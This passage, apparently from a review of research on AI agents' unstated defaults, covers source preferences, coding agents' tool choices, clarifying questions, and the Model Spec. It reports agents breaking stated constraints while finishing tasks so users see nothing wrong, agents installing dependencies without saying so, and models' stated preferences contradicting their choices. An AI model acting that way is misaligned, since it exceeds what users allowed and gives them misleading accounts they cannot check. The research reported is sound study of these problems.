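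Models' stated preferences among sources can be misleading too. Khan and colleagues had models choose between articles attributed to different sources, and also asked them directly which of two sources was better. Agreement between the two rankings varied widely across models and types of source, and the stated preferences were generally stronger. When news outlets were labelled only with their number of followers on X, GPT-4.1-Mini tended to favour outlets with fewer followers when asked directly, but outlets with more followers when choosing between stories.

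Some disagreement between the rankings is reasonable. A direct question about journals doesn't specify a paper, so a model might rank the *New England Journal of Medicine* highly in general and still not choose it for a paper on computer vision. The reversal on followers is harder to defend, because both versions of the question were about journalistic standards. A user who asks an agent which outlets it trusts may get a confident answer that poorly predicts what the agent will choose.

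### A coding agent's usual tools

Programmers often let an agent choose the products their software will depend on. A request to "add user authentication", for example, doesn't specify which login service to use or whether to use one at all. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, sent Claude Code 2,430 requests that covered 20 kinds of tool without naming a product. They used three models and four small starter projects, worded each request in five ways and ran every version three times.

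A main choice was identifiable in 2,073 of the responses. Claude Code had strong defaults for some jobs. It chose Stripe in 91% of responses about taking payments, and GitHub Actions in 94% of those about automatically testing and releasing code. Redux, a well-known library for managing the data in a web page, was never its first choice, although it was mentioned 23 times.

Other defaults depended on the project. Claude Code chose Vercel for hosting every time in the two JavaScript web projects and Railway 82% of the time in the Python one. The prompt's wording mattered less, but still changed the most common choice in about a quarter of cases. In 136 responses, the agent asked a clarifying question and made no choice.

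Ong and Vikati acknowledge they can't tell whether a tool Claude Code recommends 90% of the time is better than its rivals or just more common in the training data. One result suggests that the age of the data matters. To connect the largest JavaScript project to a database, Sonnet 4.5 chose Prisma 79% of the time, while the newer Opus 4.6 always chose Drizzle, a more recent product. That comparison uses at most 15 responses per model.

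### Building instead of buying

In 12% of the responses with a clear choice, Claude Code wrote the feature itself instead of adopting a product. It did so 69% of the time for feature flags (switches that turn parts of a program on or off) and every time for logins in the Python project. Ong and Vikati checked 50 of these cases by hand and found that about 80% were genuine.

Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses*, published in July 2026, repeated the requests with newer models. The share of custom code was 11% to 14% for the three models from the first study, 20.5% for Opus 4.8 and 21.4% for Fable 5. The change was greatest for caching (keeping a copy of data so that a program can reuse it quickly). Sonnet 4.5 had never written its own cache, but Fable did so 57% of the time. For payments, Fable still chose Stripe in all 21 responses.

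Sensible users differ on whether to build or buy. Custom code needs no subscription or outside account, but the user has to maintain it and, for logins, keep it secure. A student with no budget might prefer custom code, while a clinic that stores patients' records would probably want an established service. An agent that builds by default favours saving money and staying independent over having a specialist company look after the feature.

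The reasons Fable gave suggest that some of these choices came from sound inference. In one response, it wrote that a simple cache was right for a single-process program and that Redis, a widely used caching product, could replace it later. Fable named Redis as the eventual replacement for all 16 of its custom caches, and it named a possible replacement product for about a third of its 163 custom builds.

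The test conditions may also have encouraged building. In another response, Fable wrote its own login system because Supabase, an online database and login service, needed an account and keys that only the user could create. A real user could have created them in a few minutes, but the test had no user.

Amplifying attributes the rise in custom code to the newer generation of models, partly because Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made the same choice about whether to write custom code in 95% of the cases it compared. But the firm tested the older models in February and the newer two from June onwards. A change to Claude Code itself in between could have affected both newer models in the same way.

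Amplifying (2026) also has a commercial interest in the subject. It advertises services that measure how often coding agents choose a company's product and test ways to increase that rate, and these services are worth more if agents' defaults are strong and influential. The firm wrote the requests itself rather than drawing them from users. Claude Code also identified the main choice in each of its own responses, which could have introduced a consistent error.

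OpenAI's Codex, like Anthropic's Claude Code, tends to write custom code. Ong (2026), in *What Codex Actually Chooses (vs Claude Code)*, gave both agents the same requests in 12 categories. Their most common choice was the same in seven categories, and in six of those it was to write custom code.

### Defaults in existing projects

Agents working on real software seldom make these choices. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that five coding agents had proposed to public projects. Only 1.3% added a new dependency, meaning an outside library that the project did not already use. The agents imported 3,988 different external libraries, a much wider variety than the staged requests would suggest. This is probably because established projects have already chosen most of their libraries. An agent's defaults therefore matter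 most at the start of a project, when a choice can affect years of later work.

Lulla and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* that an agent asked for a login feature may install a library without mentioning it in its reply. The user might learn of it only from a later security or licence check. Lulla and colleagues have designed an experiment to measure how fully Claude Code and Codex disclose new dependencies.

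Even a default that an agent follows consistently may be easy to displace. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave four coding agents six choices between two ways of writing code that worked equally well, such as returning a task's ID as a number or as text. When the project contained no relevant examples, all four agents favoured the same option in each pair. When all the existing examples used the other option, the agents followed them in 359 of 360 trials. The request had told the agents to follow the project's conventions, so the examples alone may not have been enough. Song and colleagues, however, found that instructions changed some of the 23 behaviours far more easily than others.

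The instruction to follow the codebase's conventions did not specify which code to copy when the examples disagreed. The codebase had three files for handling tasks and three for handling projects, and the agents had to add a feature for tasks. They adopted the less usual style 96% of the time when only the task files used it, and 4% of the time when only the project files did. The agents in effect treated the files closest to the new feature as the relevant ones. Many programmers would do the same, but one who had recently rewritten the project files as a model for the rest would have wanted the agents to copy those.

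## Experiments on revealing and overriding an agent's priorities

That programmer could have told the agents which files to copy, and probably would have if they had known that the agents faced a choice. The agents could also have asked. Some researchers have tested whether agents' questions bring out what the user has left unsaid, and others have tested whether instructions or further training change what agents do by default.

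### Two return times

In *From Questions to Decisions*, researchers gave agents 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning staff, and withheld some of the facts. A simulated "operator" knew these facts but answered only questions about a specific object, such as one vehicle, so an agent couldn't get everything at once by asking whether there were any other constraints. The researchers told the agents that their first plan would count.

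In one task, an agent plans rides for two vehicles while trying to keep the total distance short. The records say vehicle 1 must return by 11:40, but today it has to be back by 10:00. Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40. The two facts sound equally important, but only the first changes the best plan. The researchers call the second fact a "twin" of the first. An agent that asks about whatever sounds important should learn relevant facts and twins equally often, while one that works out what could change its plan should learn the relevant facts more often.

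To identify the relevant facts, the researchers gave each plan $x$ a loss $\ell(x;\theta)$ under each version $\theta$ of the problem. The loss is 1 if nobody could carry out the plan. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to 1. The regret from not knowing a fact $h$ is

$$\Delta_h=\min_x\max\{\ell(x;\theta),\ \ell(x;\theta_h)\},$$

where $\theta$ is the problem without the fact and $\theta_h$ the problem with it. This is the worst-case loss of the safest plan open to an agent that doesn't know which problem it faces. For vehicle 1's return time, the regret is 0.353 if the agent knows only the records, because the shortest plan that gets the vehicle back by 10:00 is 35.3% longer than the shortest plan without that deadline. For vehicle 2 it is zero, because the same plan is best either way.

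Three of the four models tested asked questions regularly. Before making their first plan, they learned 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the twins. The fourth, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked almost nothing. The models' first plans were impossible to carry out on 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when the researchers supplied all the facts at the start. On a set of 17 larger problems, GPT-6.1 Sol learned only 37% of the relevant facts even though it asked about 11 questions per task, and none of the models learned relevant facts more often than twins.

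The comparison with twins is somewhat unfair to the agents, because an agent deciding whether to ask about vehicle 2 doesn't know that the answer will be 10:40. An answer of 9:30 might have changed the plan, so the question could have been worth asking. The value of information averages over all possible answers, whereas the regret covers only the true one. Even a very good questioner would therefore learn some twins, but it should not have missed about half of the facts that mattered.

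Most of the hidden facts were circumstances, such as a broken-down truck. Only 9% changed what the plan should try to achieve. The test therefore mainly measures whether agents find out about a user's situation, and only slightly whether they find out the user's priorities.

Users can sometimes make up for questions the agent didn't ask by correcting the result. When 19 people played the operator in 79 sessions, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan didn't state the fact that would have fixed it. Even so, the share of impossible plans fell from 32.9% to 7.6% after up to two revisions. But the software showed these people whether each plan met the true conditions. The traveller going to Lisbon would get no such warning about a complaint that the agent had ignored.

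### Agents ask when they are stuck

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of missing information. They took 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on folders, and wrote versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models in four harnesses attempted every version three times, making 20,160 runs in total. The table shows some of the results. A run counts as a success if the agent finishes the task and obeys the rules.

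| Request | Finished the task | Obeyed the rules | Estimated gain in success from clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 24.1 points |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 9.6 points |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 3.1 points |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 3.2 points |

Huang and colleagues scored agents on rules that the request had left out, so the 4.7% does not mean that agents disobeyed instructions. The row for ambiguous constraints is better evidence of disobedience, because the agents in those runs had some sign of a restriction and still broke it more than half the time. They usually finished the task, so a user who checked only the finished work would find nothing wrong.

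Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. To estimate what answers would have been worth, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run in which the agent asked something with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete request. The gain is

$$g=\mathbb{E}[C(F-J)],$$

where $C$ is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, $J$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $F$ is the success rate on the complete request.

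These figures give a rough idea of how often agents asked. With constraints missing, no run succeeded, so $J$ was always 0. $F$ averaged 76.5%, so a gain of 3.2 points implies that agents asked in only about 4% of runs. With the goal missing, the same calculation gives at least 30%. Agents seem to ask mainly when they can't otherwise continue. An agent can finish a job without knowing which files are off limits, just as it can continue after compaction without its standing rules.

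The harness strongly affects how often agents ask for clarification. When requests were unclear, agents running in the NullClaw harness asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. If an agent never asks, the reason may therefore be the harness's design as much as the model's disposition.

### Questions that miss the gap

Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaCUABench*, studied what agents ask about. They had a language model play 44 invented people, who reworded 74 web tasks in their own way, sometimes leaving out requirements or adding new ones. Nine models asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24% of the questions concerned a requirement the user had omitted. On average, the models met 69% of the requirements with the original instructions and 44% with the reworded ones.

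The researchers then required one model, GPT-6 Astra, to ask at least one question before acting, but its average on the reworded requests fell from 43.4% to 42.1%. Giving the model a profile of the user with 37 attributes, including age, income and education, did not help either. On tasks that involved finding information, the profile lowered the share of requirements the model met by 2.7 points, and by 7.0 points for older users. The model also gave older users shorter answers, which may explain their larger drop. A profile can suggest that someone prefers a short answer without showing which details they don't need.

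These scores understate how well the agents served their users, because Li and colleagues marked the results against the original instructions. One simulated older user wanted to confirm a fixed price before the agent sent a job offer. The agent stopped before sending it and so failed the task, but the user rated it 5 out of 5. Better questions from the agent would have fixed only part of the problem. Among the cases where rewording lowered the score, 17.1% lost points only on requirements that the user never mentioned. In 59.9%, the agent acted on what the user mentioned and still got something wrong.

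### What a question costs

An agent that asks about everything saves the user little work. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model a person who supervises several agents at once. Each agent lacks one fact, which it can look for in existing records or request from the person. The total cost includes searching, interrupting the person, the time they take to answer, and each period a task remains unfinished.

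Suppose an agent wants to know whether the Lisbon traveller needs a quiet room. There is a probability $p$ that old emails contain the answer, and if they do, each search finds it with probability $\alpha$. After $k$ failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

$$q(k)=\frac{p\,\alpha(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

With $p=0.6$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the chance is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second and 14% for the third. The agent should eventually stop searching and ask, but when it should do so depends on more than its own uncertainty. If it has other work to do, such as checking which hotels have free rooms, it may do better to ask early, because the traveller can reply while it works. If other agents are also waiting for the traveller, which question the traveller should answer first depends on all of the tasks. In 864 simulated cases, a method that estimates how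 much pairs of tasks delay each other cut the total cost by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three standard rules.

Wang and colleagues assume that each agent already knows which fact it lacks. Results from AM-Bench suggest that agents often fail to identify the missing fact, or notice a gap and continue anyway. Someone also has to decide how much an interruption matters relative to a delay, which is itself a value judgment.

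### Telling an agent not to favour a source

Users can avoid some questions by stating their priorities in advance, but the wording matters a great deal. When Khan and colleagues instructed models not to favour any news source, this did little to even out their choices among AllSides articles and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist ones. Naming something to prioritise worked better. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest Amazon seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price. An instruction to prioritise delivery time raised its choice of the faster seller from 53.9% to 69.3%.

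Khan and colleagues see these results as consistent, because ignoring a preference is a different task from following a new one. An agent told not to favour any outlet still has to choose an article, and the instruction gives it no other standard for doing so. The agent may also not treat trust in a reliable outlet as favouritism.

In their study of source preference, Song and colleagues tested this more directly with pairs of products that met the same requirements, one from a site the model preferred and one from a site it avoided. In one test, they added the same acceptable price to both listings. In another, they told the model that the web address had no relation to the price, and in a third, they told it that the avoided retailer was usually cheap.

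| Model | No intervention | Same price added to both | Told that site and price are unrelated | Told that the avoided site is usually cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

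(The figures show how often each model chose the product from the preferred site.)

The two studies agree more than they first seem to, because in both, forbidding an inference had almost no effect, while giving the model other information changed its choices. A model that has to pick a product without knowing the price must still guess it, and telling the model that the site is uninformative doesn't improve the guess. A stated price makes guessing unnecessary, and a claim that the other retailer is cheap replaces one guess with another. This approach is harder to apply to news articles, because no single figure could replace an outlet's reputation for accuracy.

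Missing prices explain much more of the preference in some models than in others. A model with no preference would choose each site 50% of the time. Tulu-3-8B chose the preferred site 37.6 percentage points more often than that, and adding the prices removed about three-quarters of the excess. For Qwen3.5-27B the excess was 46.4 points, and adding the prices removed only 6% of it. Qwen's preference may instead reflect assumptions about delivery or returns, or it may be a preference for the site itself. Telling Qwen that the other site was cheap still had a large effect, so that statement may work partly as a general endorsement.

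Countering a preconception requires someone to know which site the agent avoids, and the correction may be false. An agent that believes an expensive shop is cheap will still serve its user badly, for a different reason. When the missing fact is available, it is safer to have the agent look it up before choosing. Balanced training doesn't require a false claim, and it brought three small models close to an even split between Amazon and its rivals, but most users can't retrain their agent.

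### Changing habits

The other team of Song and colleagues, which built AgentHabit, tried to change how agents work more generally. They instructed two of Google's Gemma models to adopt the behaviour each showed least often on each of 23 axes. The results varied widely, but on average the requested behaviour rose from 3.6% to 23.0% of cases in Gemma 4 31B and from 3.3% to 21.5% in the smaller Gemma 4 12B.

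| Axis | Larger model, before and after | Smaller model, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Use of decorative symbols | 16.5% → 98.4% | 3.2% → 96.5% |
| Guidance on next steps | 0.3% → 45.0% | 0.5% → 22.9% |
| Timing of web searches | 4.3% → 37.2% | 4.7% → 28.3% |
| Handling of missing information | 1.6% → 11.6% | 1.6% → 1.6% |
| Showing which sources support a claim | 4.1% → 6.6% | 3.2% → 8.5% |
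| Describing its work as it goes | 0.6% → 2.7% | 7.6% → 17.4% |

Decorative symbols are easy to add. Handling missing information differently is harder because a model first has to notice that something is missing, which may explain why that habit barely changed. But difficulty doesn't explain the whole pattern, because a model should easily be able to cite sources throughout an answer. A user who wants to check an agent's evidence can't rely on getting citations by asking for them once.

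Asking for the rarest behaviour is a demanding test, and few users would want some of the behaviours requested, such as searching the web only after giving a first substantial answer. Users may have more success asking for something an agent already does fairly often. Mostly the same changes were difficult to make in both models (a correlation of 0.91 across 22 axes), so a developer could test one model to learn which habits will be hard to change in a closely related one.

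Training one model on another's work also failed to transfer the other model's habits. Song and colleagues trained Gemma 4 12B on trajectories from Claude Opus 5, using one method that teaches Gemma to imitate Opus and another that teaches it to prefer Opus's trajectories to its own. On their scale, where 1 means identical profiles, Gemma's similarity to Opus was 0.604 before training, 0.601 after imitation training and 0.607 after preference training. The trained models' similarity to the original Gemma was 0.908 and 0.932 respectively, so some habits had changed, but not towards Opus overall.

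This result contrasts with the training on invented shop names, where pairs of products were enough to make small models favour one shop. Each of those pairs showed the same narrow choice, while a trajectory mixes dozens of choices with the details of a particular task. The benchmark also had only 86 tasks to learn from. A company with far more data and a separate reward for each habit might do much better.

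### Who should set the defaults

Agents ask about few of the details people leave out, so defaults will continue to settle most small choices. Some developers publish rules for how their models should fill these gaps. OpenAI does so in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what someone wants. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers who build products on its models direct them within those boundaries, and users direct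 the work subject to both.

In an earlier explanation of the Spec, OpenAI argued that models should follow this chain of command rather than decide for themselves which instructions serve society. Otherwise, the company wrote, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

Instructing a model to follow the user's intentions helps only if the context contains evidence of them. An agent that remembers three earlier trips on which the traveller asked for a quiet room can reasonably keep the complaint about the bar. On a first trip it has to guess. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, and objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Unstated preferences often produce difficult cases, because a sensible user could want either option.

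The best argument for giving users control is that they live with the results and want different things. The crowdworkers who did 30 everyday tasks agreed so little that any single default would have disappointed many of them. A shared default can also shift a lot of business between sellers without any user choosing that outcome.

However, setting priorities takes attention. A settings page for all 23 of AgentHabit's axes would be tiresome, and most people would probably leave it alone. An agent can reduce the burden by remembering answers. If knowing how far a traveller is willing to walk improves each hotel booking by 0.05 on some scale, and the effort of answering is equivalent to 0.2 on that scale, the question isn't worth asking for one trip, but it is for five if the agent stores the answer. Stored answers can also mislead, since someone who wants a quiet hotel before a conference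 may want one with a bar on holiday.

People may also have no preference to report. A traveller who has never thought about what a ten-minute walk is worth might tell an agent that they want to be near the venue, then change their mind when they learn it costs €40 more. Showing them two actual hotels would help them decide, but the agent's choice of which two could influence the decision. Questions can also prompt new demands. When Li and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra ask a question even though it had the full original instructions, its score on tasks such as ordering food fell from 58.3% to 47.2%, because the simulated user replied with constraints that weren't in the instructions. Real people might also add constraints when asked, and it is hard to tell whether they already had those preferences or formed them in response to the question.

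Providers also have good reasons to withhold some choices from users. A traveller shouldn't be able to have an agent threaten a hotel with false reviews to get a discount, because that would harm the hotel. That reason doesn't apply to the balance between price and distance, because the traveller pays for the room and does the walking. Commercial restrictions fall between these cases. A hotel chain could reasonably offer an assistant that books only its own rooms, but a traveller who mistook it for a general search tool would be misled. Undisclosed limits look the same to the user as ordinary relevance filtering, because in both cases a hotel is missing from the list.

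### Checking that a change held

A user has to know that a priority exists before changing it. Comparing results is a better way to find out than asking the agent, since models describe their own habits unreliably. The traveller could run the Lisbon search twice, once asking for the cheapest suitable hotel and once for the nearest. If the searches return different hotels, the original request left the agent a choice that affects the outcome. If they return the same hotel, either it is both the cheapest and the nearest suitable one, or the agent ignored at least one of the instructions.

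The experiments on wording suggest that a traveller who knows about the choice would do better to name the preferred trade-off, such as paying up to €20 more to save a ten-minute walk, than to ask the agent to be unbiased. One good result afterwards is weak evidence that the instruction worked, because the agent might have made the same choice without it. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the cheapest seller in 48.4% of cases without being told to. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% at the usual significance level, a tester would need nearly 80 independent runs with the instruction and as many without. Few users would do this for a hotel booking, so this testing falls to developers and outside auditors.

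They would also need to repeat the test after each model update and late in long sessions, because compaction can remove an instruction that the harness doesn't store separately. They should also measure the instruction's side effects. When Khan and colleagues told models to prioritise fast delivery, the models gave less weight to price. A test that recorded only delivery times would have missed this.
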